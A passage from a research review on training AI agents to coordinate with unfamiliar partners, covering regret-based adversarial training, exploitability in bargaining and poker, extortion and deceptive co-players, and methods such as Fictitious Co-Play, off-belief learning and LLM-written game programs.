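With a fixed partner, regret is a constant minus the agent's return, so reducing regret raises the return. Using regret instead of return changes only which partners and kitchens the agent trains with. You et al.'s argument that regret is unsuitable for cooperative games because agents there need to work towards a shared reward is therefore weak.

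A more likely explanation is that the regret-based methods estimated regret poorly. They used "positive value loss", which is high when an episode goes better than the agent's network predicted. *No Regrets*, a study of how such methods pick training environments, found that the usual estimates track the agent's success rate, not its regret. Agents therefore spend much of their training in environments they have already mastered. This fits the Overcooked results, where the kitchens MAESTRO stored for further practice became easier over time, while those the low-return method stored became harder. Villin and colleagues, by contrast, trained a best response to each partner.

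The two studies also differ in what the adversary could choose. You et al. varied the kitchen as well as the partner, so a low return might reflect an awkward layout. Their partners were earlier versions of the agent, which offer less variety than separately trained groups. The agents trained with random choice always trained with themselves, so only their kitchens were random.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the best method in both favoured cases with low returns. The results differ on whether choosing cases by regret beats choosing them at random, but Villin et al.'s evidence for regret was within the margin of error. The low-return method probably avoided hopeless cases because a program had removed kitchens where the chefs couldn't reach what they needed, and because the partners had all trained to cooperate. You et al. acknowledge that it still sometimes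 picks cases too hard to learn from.

Chaudhary and colleagues use a less computationally demanding estimate of regret to guide the adversary that searches their frozen model of cooperative partners. They subtract the agent's score with a partner from the score that partner gets with a copy of itself. A saboteur scores nothing with a copy of itself, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. But the estimate can also miss useful partners, such as a chef who only delivers soup, who would score zero with a copy of itself but might do well with a chef who cooks. In tests with people in Overcooked, agents trained this way did better than agents from five earlier methods. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, choose partners by "learnability" instead of regret, favouring those with whom the agent sometimes succeeds and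 sometimes fails.

### Limiting how far a partner may stray

Another way to keep an adversary's play reasonable is to limit how far it can change a normal partner's behaviour. Yu and colleagues did this in Hanabi after finding that agents score higher with partners that resemble their training partner. Their method, similarity-based robust training, starts with 400 rounds of ordinary self-play. For the next 100 rounds, the partner makes its usual move with probability 0.8 and a different move otherwise.

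Yu and colleagues tried three ways to choose the different move: the one the network rates lowest, the one it rates second best, and a random legal move. The lowest-rated move is the adversarial choice, but random moves worked best. They suggest that random moves expose the agent to the widest range of possible partners. A partner who makes the worst available move on every fifth turn is also unlike most strangers, who usually try to play well.

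With random moves, the method raised the average scores of the three algorithms tested by 0.9, 2.2 and 1.9 points out of 25 when their agents played with partners trained by other algorithms. The reported standard error of each average was about 0.2, which is probably too small because the same agents appear in many pairings. With partners trained by the same algorithm, the gains were 2.2, 3.7 and 0.6 points, and the last could be due to chance.

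The earlier bound isn't useful even with a limit this strict. Changing one move in five gives a distance of 0.4. For a game of 50 turns with at most one point per turn, the bound would then allow the score to fall by 500 points, which is 20 times a perfect Hanabi score.

### Searching for many failures at once

In the prisoner's dilemma, the adversary concentrated on one partner, so the agent wasn't trained on its other weaknesses. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by searching for many different failures in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. Their method, MADRID, tests a finished agent without retraining it. They applied it to TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football.

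MADRID varies the starting positions of the ball and 20 of the players. It divides the pitch into 160 areas and uses 51 reference teams, consisting of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programmed teams. For every combination of ball area and reference team, it keeps the position where TiZero appears to do worst, so it can store up to 8,160 failures. It finds new ones by slightly moving the players and ball in a stored position and estimating

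regret = the reference team's result against TiZero − TiZero's result against itself

Each result is 1 for scoring first, −1 for conceding first and 0 if neither side scores in a short match.

TiZero did better than the reference teams when play started from completely random positions, so its estimated regret was slightly negative. But a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, scored own goals and failed to tackle an opponent who ran slowly with the ball. Some of the recorded failures may be luck, because each estimate averages only four matches and the search keeps the positions with the highest estimated regret.

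Samvelyan and colleagues propose retraining agents on the positions MADRID finds. The same kind of search could find the worst partner within each style of play. An agent trained with these partners would still meet cooperators, even if defectors lowered its score the most. The researchers haven't tested this partner search, and practicing from unusual positions wouldn't by itself teach an agent a stranger's conventions.

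### When preparing for the worst also helps on average

The clearest evidence on when worst-case training helps comes from comparing tasks. Wang, Rahman and colleagues tested several methods on a foraging game and five Overcooked kitchens, using 9 to 13 unseen partners per task. One method trained the agent with an adversarial partner that tried to minimise the team's return. This method did best of all in Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where each chef has everything needed to work alone. In the Forced Coordination kitchen and the foraging game, where a partner can prevent any success, it did worst of the methods they compared with their own.

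Their own method, ROTATE, had the highest average in the other five tasks. It trains new partners to maximise the agent's regret but also rewards them for being able to work well with someone:

partner's objective = the agent's regret + λ × the partner's return with its best response

A larger λ guarantees a more competent partner. If possible scores run from 0 to 240 and λ is 3, the partner must be able to earn at least 180 with its best response.

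A partner can meet that condition and still be impossible for the agent to work with. A robot chef, for example, could cook well with a teammate who keeps away but shut down for good if anyone comes close. It would pass a competence test run from the start of the game but ruin every game with an agent that approached it. ROTATE therefore also tests the partner's competence starting from situations that arise when it plays with the agent. In Counter Circuit, a moderate λ gave the best results with unseen partners. Partners trained with a larger λ were easier to work with, but training with them prepared the agent less well for unseen partners.

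*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* compares adversarial training with and without the requirement that the adversary be rational, using a version of STORM, the coin-collecting game. Training without the requirement produced an agent that scored zero in every test, while training with it produced one that scored 0.72 and 0.88 against two kinds of rational attack. An agent trained by self-play scored 0.96 against one of these attacks but only 0.16 against the other, which searched for partners that a different agent could work with.

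Worst-case training must also give a good average when a single policy can come close to a best response with every partner in a set, and that set represents the partners the agent will meet later. This is because an agent's average regret can't be higher than its largest regret. If its largest regret over the set is r, its average return is within r of the best possible average, whatever the mix of partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the maximin policy's largest regret was 9, more than its average return, so its worst-case guarantee gave little information about how well it would do with cooperators. The kitchen experiments didn't meet the condition either. The maximin agents' largest regret with unseen partners was 266, well above their average score of 196, so the theory didn't guarantee the good average they achieved.

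## Does cooperating readily with strangers make an agent exploitable?

In a mixed-motive game, a co-player can profit from the agent's willingness to cooperate, so designers can't dismiss such co-players as saboteurs.

### Two players and two rules

Suppose an agent and its co-player have to settle on a rule for sharing the proceeds of a joint project. If both choose rule A, the agent gains 3 and the co-player gains 2. If both choose rule B, these gains are reversed. If they choose different rules, neither gains anything.

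An agent that insists on A gets 3 with a co-player who goes along with it and 0 with one who insists on B. An agent that yields can always reach agreement with a co-player who insists, but a co-player who knows this can insist on B and limit the agent to 2.

Two yielding players can also fail. If each chooses the rule that the other prefers, they choose different rules and get 0. If the game repeats and each copies the other's last choice, they swap rules forever. A better flexible policy picks a rule at random each round until the two choices match, then keeps to that rule. This wastes one round on average, whether the partner is a player who always insists on the same rule or one who follows the same policy.

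In a long game, the wasted rounds hardly matter. If a fraction q of strangers insist on B and the rest are flexible, the agent's average gain per round is about

insisting on A: 3(1 − q)

being flexible: 2q + 2.5(1 − q)

An agent earns more by insisting when fewer than one in five strangers insist on B. Its gain from taking advantage of strangers grows as they cooperate more readily.

### Several ideas of fairness

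*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls a game like this a bargaining problem. It has several Pareto-optimal equilibria, and the players disagree about which is best. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if neither player could do better without the other doing worse.

The game above is symmetric, so an obvious fair solution is to toss a coin that both players see, which gives each an expected 2.5. Suppose instead that rule A gives the players 4 and 1, and rule B gives them 2 each. A has the higher total (5 rather than 4), but B is better for the worse-off player (2 rather than 1). A shared coin toss gives average gains of 3 and 1.5, which maximises their product, another well-known standard of fairness.

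Each of these standards is a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome by what each player gets. All three are impartial, because swapping the players' names doesn't change the score. Normative disagreement arises when designers train agents separately with different welfare functions. Some demands can't be defended by any impartial welfare function. For example, none would favour gains of 1 and 11 over gains of 15 and 10.

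### What "exploitable" means in a bargaining problem

Suppose that each player brings its half of the equilibrium it prefers. Then

each player's return ≤ its return in the equilibrium it likes less

In the game with two rules, each player can get at most 2 and actually gets 0. The bound holds because an agent in the B equilibrium can't gain by switching to its A policy, and the same is true of its co-player in the A equilibrium, with the policies reversed. Stastny and colleagues state the bound for any mismatched pair but prove it only for this pairing. If both players yield, their argument shows only that each player gets no more than the higher of its two equilibrium returns.

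The trade-off follows from the bound of 2 on the co-player's payoff. A flexible agent lets a co-player who insists on B get 3, so a co-player who would have accepted A now gains by insisting on B. The flexible policy therefore can't belong to the A equilibrium, and Stastny and colleagues call a policy exploitable in this sense.

In a zero-sum game, an exploitable agent can end up with less than it could have guaranteed itself. The yielding agent gives up its chance of 3, but it still gets 2 from an insister. The most it could guarantee itself in a single round is 1.2, by choosing A 40% of the time.

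In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023) train an agent for the worst response its co-players might make while roughly pursuing their own interests, which is a middle course between trusting them and treating them as hostile. A tax policy trained this way raised welfare in a simulated economy by up to 15%, even with unfamiliar taxpayers who didn't act perfectly rationally. The basic method assumes that the agent commits to a policy and the others react. In the game with two rules, that assumption favours insisting on A, because a rational co-player would then choose A too. But the agent would get 0 if the co-player had already committed to B.

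### Agents that disagree about fairness

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually still cooperated. In two asymmetric bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when both agents had trained with the same welfare function and sharply when they had trained with different ones.

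One of these problems was a modified coin game. Both players must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it than the other. Each "disagreement coin" can be collected by only one player, acting alone. A utilitarian agent, which maximises the total reward, always goes for the cooperation coin. An inequity-averse agent also penalises unequal rewards, so it favours letting the worse-off player occasionally take a disagreement coin.

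The agents played a form of tit-for-tat. Each used one network policy to cooperate according to its welfare function and another to punish detected defection by minimising the co-player's reward. In the table, 0 means cooperation failed completely and 1 means the best possible result under one of the two welfare functions.

| First player accepts | Second player accepts utilitarian only | Inequity-averse only | Either |
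|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian first player and an inequity-averse second player scored only 0.12. With the welfare functions swapped, the score was 0.92. The higher score makes sense if the first player gains more from the cooperation coin, because the utilitarian second player would then ask for less than the inequity-averse first player was willing to give. Different ideas of fairness seem to cause trouble only when the players' demands conflict. Some agents also mistook the other's idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

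The proposed remedy gives an agent several acceptable welfare functions. If its co-player seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes only when the co-player's behaviour looks like real defection. This raised the score from 0.12 to 0.91 when the first player was flexible and to 0.69 when the second was.

Flexibility also had drawbacks. With a utilitarian first player, a flexible second player scored 0.69, while a utilitarian one scored 0.82. An agent that accepts either welfare function will also end up following whichever one an inflexible co-player prefers. The designers wrote the list of welfare functions by hand, and the agents knew each other's rewards, which strangers usually wouldn't.

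### Safe and adaptive policies in poker

Players in a zero-sum game have no rule to agree on, but designers must still choose between a policy that is hard to exploit and one that responds to how opponents play. Lanctot and colleagues, who ran the laser-tag experiment, compared training methods in Leduc hold'em. Neural fictitious self-play trains a network to imitate the average of its own past behaviour, which tends towards an equilibrium. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, builds a collection of policies by training each new one as a best response to a mixture of the opponent's existing policies.

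Fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability than PSRO and a parallel version of it, but the two PSRO methods earned more against fixed opponents, including a random player and two programs made with a standard poker algorithm.

As in matching pennies, an equilibrium policy in poker is safe but doesn't fully exploit an opponent's habits. An adaptive policy can bluff more often against someone who folds too much, but the opponent can then profit by calling those bluffs.

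Lanctot and colleagues presume that PSRO earned more because its policies adapted during play. They didn't test this separately, and a single hand of Leduc gives little evidence about an opponent, so the policies may instead have learned to exploit common mistakes. PSRO's higher exploitability may also result from mixing whole policies, whereas Lanctot and colleagues believe that fictitious self-play learns more accurate probabilities for decisions late in a hand.

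*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) tests a poker network that tracks an opponent's habits from hand to hand. Against 12 flawed opponents, the network won an average of 0.106 big blinds (a standard betting unit) per hand more than an equilibrium policy. Nearly two thirds of the total gain came from one reckless opponent, and the network did worse than the equilibrium policy against four of the 12. The opponents all had fixed habits, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an opponent changed its play to mislead the network.

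### Taking advantage of an agent that adapts

An agent can judge its co-player correctly and still get a bad deal. Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The co-player uses a simple form of extortion: it always defects after the agent defects, and cooperates 60% of the time after the agent cooperates. The agent's best response is to keep cooperating, which earns it 1.8 per round instead of about 1 for constant defection, while the co-player earns 3.8.

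Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that trained networks can be vulnerable to extortion. They trained agents with randomly generated co-players in games of 100 rounds. The agents learned to work out each co-player's policy from its moves and switch to a best response during the game. Weis and colleagues then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it, much as in the attacks on Go programs. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one.

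The outcome was different when both sides kept learning. Two extorters that trained against each other became more cooperative. Agents also learned to cooperate if they played half their games with each other and half with random co-players. They learned to defect if there were no random co-players or if they knew at the start whom they were facing. But if designers freeze an agent before release, it is in the same position as the agent that gave in to extortion.

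Language models can also be exploited. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents trained to influence how their co-players learn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents earned an average payoff of 3.97 per round, while their co-players averaged between 0.01 and 0.07. Co-players that started out less cooperative earned only slightly more.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that cooperative agents were exploited only moderately in games where players can read each other's programs. These agents often took defensive measures.

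### Pretending to be another type

Extortion works even when the agent's beliefs about its co-player are true, but a co-player can also exploit an agent by giving it false beliefs. Suppose an agent in matching pennies wins when the two coins match, and assumes that its opponent's past choices predict the next one. It shows whichever side the opponent has shown more often, or heads if the counts are equal. An opponent who knows this can show the opposite side and win every round.

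Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, define the deception bonus as the most a player can gain from such tactics over what it would get from the best fixed policy it could announce in advance. In randomly generated games against a learner of this kind, the average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games where the two players' payoffs were independent. Deception may therefore bring smaller gains when there is room to cooperate, but averages over random games are a poor guide to any particular game. Ahmadi and colleagues also construct games in which the bonus is arbitrarily large.

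An agent that only partly trusts its belief faces the trade-off between gain and risk described earlier. In *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) study an agent in matching pennies that acts on its belief with probability λ and otherwise tosses a fair coin. It earns up to 1 − λ less than a best response would when the belief is right, and up to 1 + λ less when the belief is wrong. They prove that no policy can reduce one of these gaps without increasing the other.

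An agent that sorts co-players into types can be deceived by a co-player that imitates another type. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ranger who can patrol one of two areas while a poacher attacks one. A type A poacher gains 3 from an unguarded area 1 but ⅓ from an unguarded area 2. A type B poacher gains 1 from either. Both types lose 1 if they attack the guarded area. The ranger's best policy is to guard area 1 three quarters of the time against type A and half the time against type B.

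A type A poacher earns an average payoff of 0 if it behaves honestly. If it imitates type B, the ranger guards area 1 only half the time, and the poacher averages 1 by attacking there. The ranger's average payoff falls from ½ to 0.

The ranger can prevent this by guarding area 1 just over half the time against an apparent type B. A real type B will then attack area 2, which lowers the ranger's payoff by about 0.005. A type A who keeps imitating type B must also attack area 2, for an average payoff of −⅓, so it no longer benefits from the imitation. The ranger must know the possible types and their payoffs to do this.

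Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 test deception of this kind on deep reinforcement learning agents. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) simulates an attacker that varies its route so that a defender misjudges its type and puts barriers in the wrong places. The paper computes both players' policies mathematically instead of training networks. No published experiment appears to pair a network trained to cooperate with strangers with a partner that first imitates a harmless type and then acts against it. One likely reason is that research on ad hoc teamwork assumes collaborative teammates, as *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) notes.

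In small zero-sum games, an agent can protect itself without detecting deception. Li and Huang designed a poker agent that calculates how much a best-responding opponent could win against each new policy, and rejects the policy if that amount exceeds a set limit. The calculation doesn't use the agent's beliefs about its opponent, so deception can reduce the agent's winnings but can't push its expected loss above the limit. The agent stayed within the limit in all 36,000 hands they checked. It still gained 6.2 times as much in Leduc poker as a method that waited for strong evidence before adapting.

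*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes a defence in which an agent detects when its co-player's behaviour fits none of the types it knows, then stops relying on its beliefs and plays defensively, for example by leaving the game. A more sophisticated deceiver can anticipate this, but has less freedom to exploit the agent. The defence could make the agent worse at cooperating, because an honest stranger with an unfamiliar convention may not fit any known type either.

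## Which training methods work with unseen partners now?

By late 2026, several training methods had produced agents that do almost as well with partners from other training runs as with partners from their own. Results with people, or with programs that follow people's conventions, are weaker and vary more between games. In OvercookedV2 and Yokai, where trained networks still struggle, the best results come from programs written by language models.

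### Training with a varied population

Many current methods build on Fictitious Co-Play, which dates from 2021. As Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, designers train several pairs of agents by self-play with different random seeds. They save a copy of each agent from the start, middle and end of training, so the collection includes beginners and skilled players. They then freeze the collection and train a new agent to earn the highest average return with partners drawn from it.

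Later methods mostly change how designers build the population of partners. Some reward partners for behaving differently from one another, some give each partner extra rewards at random, and some train a generative model to produce new partners.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Fictitious Co-Play raised the cross-play score in Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen from 10 to 140. But it did worse than ordinary self-play in one OvercookedV2 layout, where *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reports average cross-play scores of 1 for Fictitious Co-Play and 36 for self-play. The Fictitious Co-Play agents scored only 22 with their own partners in that layout.

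*PopGen* (2026) reports that Fictitious Co-Play agents still scored zero with their worst unseen partner in two games, one of them Overcooked. It proposes training with a more varied population, and agents trained this way changed roles to suit their partner. They took the dish and served the soup if the partner fetched onions, and fetched onions if the partner took the dish.

### Inferring the partner's strategy

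An agent that trains with a large population may settle on one compromise policy instead of learning to adapt. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and picks one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number from the letter. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, but either player can opt out for 0. Bob learns the true number after every round, so he could work out Alice's code as they play. A single network playing Bob did about as well as their proposed method when there were few training partners, but did worse when there were many.

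Their method trains several specialists and chooses between them during the game. It begins by measuring how compatible the training pairs are:

similarity of two pairs = sum of their two cross-play scores / sum of their two self-play scores

Two pairs that both drive on the left would have a similarity of 1, while a left-driving pair and a right-driving pair would be near 0. The method groups similar pairs and trains one specialist for each group. Another network predicts the partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, and the agent switches to the specialist for the group that fits best. In Overcooked, the method did better than a single policy trained with the whole population, and its advantage grew with the number of training partners.

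Inferring a partner's strategy doesn't always help. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes an agent that does this. The agent scored highest in most Overcooked kitchens, but an ordinary population-trained agent beat it in the Forced Coordination kitchen.

Predicting a partner's actions is harder when the partner is out of sight. The agent in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* estimates where its partner is and what the partner will probably do next. With 12 unseen partners, it averaged 249.0 in an open layout, compared with 141.6 for Fictitious Co-Play. In a ring-shaped layout, the scores were 125.8 and 48.3. In another layout, there was no clear difference between its score of 25.4, with a standard error of 8.9, and the best rival's 24.0.

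### Off-belief learning

Self-play agents often develop private meanings for moves. Off-belief learning prevents this by limiting what an agent may conclude from its partner's past moves. Designers start with a reference policy, and the agent learns the best way to play from the current move onward, assuming that the reference policy chose every earlier move (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*).

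If the reference policy in Hanabi picks legal moves at random, a hint that a card is red reveals only the card's colour, because a random player gives hints for no reason. The agent therefore can't learn that a hint about red means "discard your first card". Designers can then repeat the training with the learned policy as the new reference. Hints now carry more information, because the learned policy gives them for a reason. Separate training runs tend to arrive at the same meanings for hints because they all started from the same reference policy.

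*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* tested agents from the fourth repetition. In Hanabi, they averaged 24.12 with their own partners and 23.76 with agents from other runs. In the nine-card version of Yokai, similar agents scored only 4.5 and 2.8, respectively. The method also needs access to the game's simulator to generate moves that nobody played, which makes training computationally intensive.

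Benintendi and colleagues argue that removing arbitrary conventions is sometimes not enough. In their example, two agents have to pick the same card out of five, with no reason to prefer any of them. Other-Play stops the agents from always choosing the green card, but it gives them no other way to agree. Benintendi and colleagues propose showing each agent which part of the scene its partner's network is focusing on, much as people follow each other's gaze. This gave the best cross-play scores in all three games tested. But it requires a partner that shares this information in a compatible form, and most unseen partners wouldn't.

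### Strong entropy regularisation

Many training algorithms give an agent a small bonus for entropy, the randomness of its choices, so that it doesn't stop exploring too early. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove that a large enough bonus makes every run converge to the same policy, which treats interchangeable options alike. The proof covers an idealised form of training, with separate action probabilities for every possible history instead of a neural network.

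They illustrate the result with a game in which both players receive the payoff shown:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent plays 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent plays 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent trained by ordinary self-play learns to play 1 or 2. It then scores 2 with an unseen partner who made the same choice and −2 with one who didn't, for an average of 0. Playing 3 would score 1 with any partner.

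Runs stop splitting between actions 1 and 2 once the weight on the bonus passes a threshold, which is somewhere from 1.0 to 1.2. At 1.2, the agent plays action 3 about 44% of the time and each of the other actions about 28% of the time, which earns about 0.69 on average. After training, the designers make the agent always take its most probable action, which is 3, so the score rises to 1.

Self-play with a strong entropy bonus can also train neural networks to work with unseen partners. In Hanabi, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reports cross-play scores of 15.63 for ordinary self-play and 24.43 with a strong entropy bonus, while the self-play scores were almost the same (24.53 and 24.48). Forkel and colleagues used an entropy weight of 0.05 in Hanabi. In Overcooked, they found that cross-play could keep improving up to a weight of 0.50, while the earlier studies they knew of had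 used at most 0.1. Much of self-play's failure with unseen partners in Hanabi therefore seems to come from the entropy weight, which researchers had rarely varied widely.

But the policy that all runs agree on can be bad. In Yokai, a bonus large enough to make every run agree produced extremely poor agents. The shared policy may also not suit people. With the Hanabi human proxies described earlier, the high-entropy agents averaged 11.64, no better than the 13.60 of ordinary self-play agents.

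### Varying the environment

Designers can also vary the environment instead of the partner. Cross-environment cooperation, introduced in 2025, trains a self-play agent in many computer-generated kitchens. The agent can't rely on one route or one counter, so it may learn habits that suit more partners.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents in a foraging game where two agents have to meet at one of two goals. Agents trained in varied environments coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with Cross Environment Co-Play, which varies partners and environments together.

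Cross Environment Co-Play first trains six partners through self-play in generated environments and saves a copy of each at three stages of training. A new agent then trains with these frozen copies, again in generated environments. The agent also has to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move. Removing this prediction task lowered cross-play scores.

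In the comparison on five standard Overcooked kitchens, Cross Environment Co-Play had the highest average cross-play score, even though it had not trained in any of them and most of the other methods had trained separately in each. In 100 other new kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen failed, and Cross Environment Co-Play again beat training in varied kitchens alone.

Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people. Each person played in one of two kitchens, with one 200-step game alongside an agent trained by each of six methods. Cross Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than the other five methods in both kitchens, and participants rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

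Its partners scored 0.299 on a measure of how much partners' choices differ in the same situation, compared with 0.309 for the partners used in Fictitious Co-Play and 0.429 for those of another population method. So the result probably depends more on combining partners with varied kitchens, or on the prediction task, than on having unusually diverse partners.

### Blocking parts of the game

State blocking, from May 2026, gets some of the same variety without building new environments. While a partner trains, the program picks one or more game states and penalises the partner more the closer it gets to them. A chef penalised for using its normal route might learn to go round the kitchen the other way. The main agent trains partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself, and it isn't told which states are blocked. The program gradually stops blocking states that the task requires,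 such as picking up a plate.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* tests state blocking in a game where four agents start together and must each reach a different destination. They can divide the destinations in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners but 77 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 236 in cross-play, and those trained with state blocking scored 957.

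The gains in Overcooked were smaller. The table gives cross-play scores:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Varied kitchens | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

State blocking's settings were tuned for each environment, which may have given it an advantage. In Counter Circuit, its score fell from 168 to 38 without the penalised partners and to 69 without copies of the agent, so the method depends on both. In tests with 40 people, it also did best in all five standard kitchens, with the fewest collisions per delivery.

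### Describing Hanabi in words

How a game is presented to a network can also affect which conventions the network learns. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, trained an agent called R3D2 by ordinary self-play but described the game in text. The usual version encodes each position as a long string of zeros and ones and gives the network a fixed list of numbered actions. R3D2 instead uses a small language model to read the position and each available action, such as "reveal blue 2", then estimates how good each action is.

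In two-player games, R3D2 scored about as well with agents from other runs as with its own partners. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that text makes the game's symmetries easier to learn, because swapping two colours changes only a few words. Text alone wasn't enough, however, since an agent that read text but chose from the fixed list had consistently lower cross-play scores.

The same R3D2 network can also play games with two to five players, because an extra player only adds text to its input. A version trained on all these game sizes cooperated better with agents trained by other methods than versions trained on one size did. However, each experiment had only three training runs, and R3D2's cross-play scores fell below its self-play scores in games with more players.

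### Programs written by language models

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* replaces reinforcement learning with language models that write policies as computer programs. Each coding agent receives the rules of a game and tools for running it, but not the simulator's source code or internet access. It has two hours to write a program, watch it play with a copy of itself, and revise it. The agent is told that the program will have to work with independently written partners, but cannot test it with one. The finished program then plays without help from the language model.

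Each model wrote six programs per game, in separate sessions with differently worded instructions. The cross-play scores come from pairing programs from different sessions.

This test uses three kinds of OvercookedV2 layout. In the demonstration layouts, the chef who can see the recipe can reveal it by starting to cook. In the grounded layouts, pressing a button displays the recipe but deducts 5 points. In the test-time layouts, the chefs have only signals with no agreed meaning, and have to learn what the signals mean from the results of deliveries. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20.

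The table compares ordinary self-play with programs written by Claude Fable 5.1. The middle column gives the best cross-play score among the earlier methods tested, which included Other-Play, Fictitious Co-Play and training from varied starting states.

| Layout | Self-play network, own partner | Self-play network, other runs | Best earlier method, other runs | Fable program, own partner | Fable program, other runs |
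|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 200 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | 83 | 158 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | 7 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 231 | 218 |

In the simple grounded layout, the networks did better with their own partners than the programs did, possibly because of the button. A program that GPT-6 Astra wrote for that layout presses the button whenever the cook needs the recipe. This loses points but works with any partner who can read the display. A pair of networks can avoid losing those points by inventing a private signal.

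Some programs for the test-time layouts learn a convention during the game. One program, written by Claude Fable 5.1, assigns probabilities to 17 possible explanations of its partner's signals, including that the signals mean nothing, and updates these probabilities after deliveries. Another program changes its own signal if the cook leaves the pot empty for 20 steps or starts on the wrong ingredient.

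Programs by less capable models did much worse. In the wide test-time layout, programs by GPT-5.6 Luna scored 67 with copies of themselves and 4 with each other. Programs by some strong models also did worse with each other. In the same layout, those by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 with copies of themselves and 120 with each other.

### Yokai and Hanabi

In Yokai, players look at face-down cards and move them to group them by colour. With nine cards and perfect memory of what they had seen, self-play networks scored 7.5 with their own partners and 1.6 with unseen partners. Among earlier methods, Other-Play had the best score with unseen partners, 4.8. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.5 with their own partners and 7.3 with unseen partners.

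In a harder version with imperfect memory, Other-Play networks scored 0 even with their own partners. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 6.9 in cross-play, above the 5.7 that pairs of people averaged over 25 games. With 16 cards, programs by both models scored 8.0 in cross-play, while a standard self-play network scored 0 with its own partner.

Hanabi was the exception. The table shows average two-player scores out of 25. Players wrote the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows a set of conventions that people use.

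| Agent | Own partner | Other runs | Human proxies | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play network | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy network | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable program | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable program, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

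The programs worked far better with the bot than the networks did, especially when the models had a written description of the bot's conventions. But the programs scored about four points less in cross-play than the best networks. The researchers suspect that it is hard to write code that tracks everything a long series of hints and plays implies, which a network with memory can learn to do from billions of moves.

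They therefore combined the two approaches. A network trained by self-play with a strong entropy bonus, plus a penalty for departing from the program's choices:

training loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × imitation loss

The program steered the network towards conventions that people use, and self-play made the network better at playing them. The hybrid nearly matched the best networks in cross-play and had the highest scores with both the human proxies and the bot. It scored more with the bot than the bot does with a copy of itself (21.05).

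### Had the models seen the games before?

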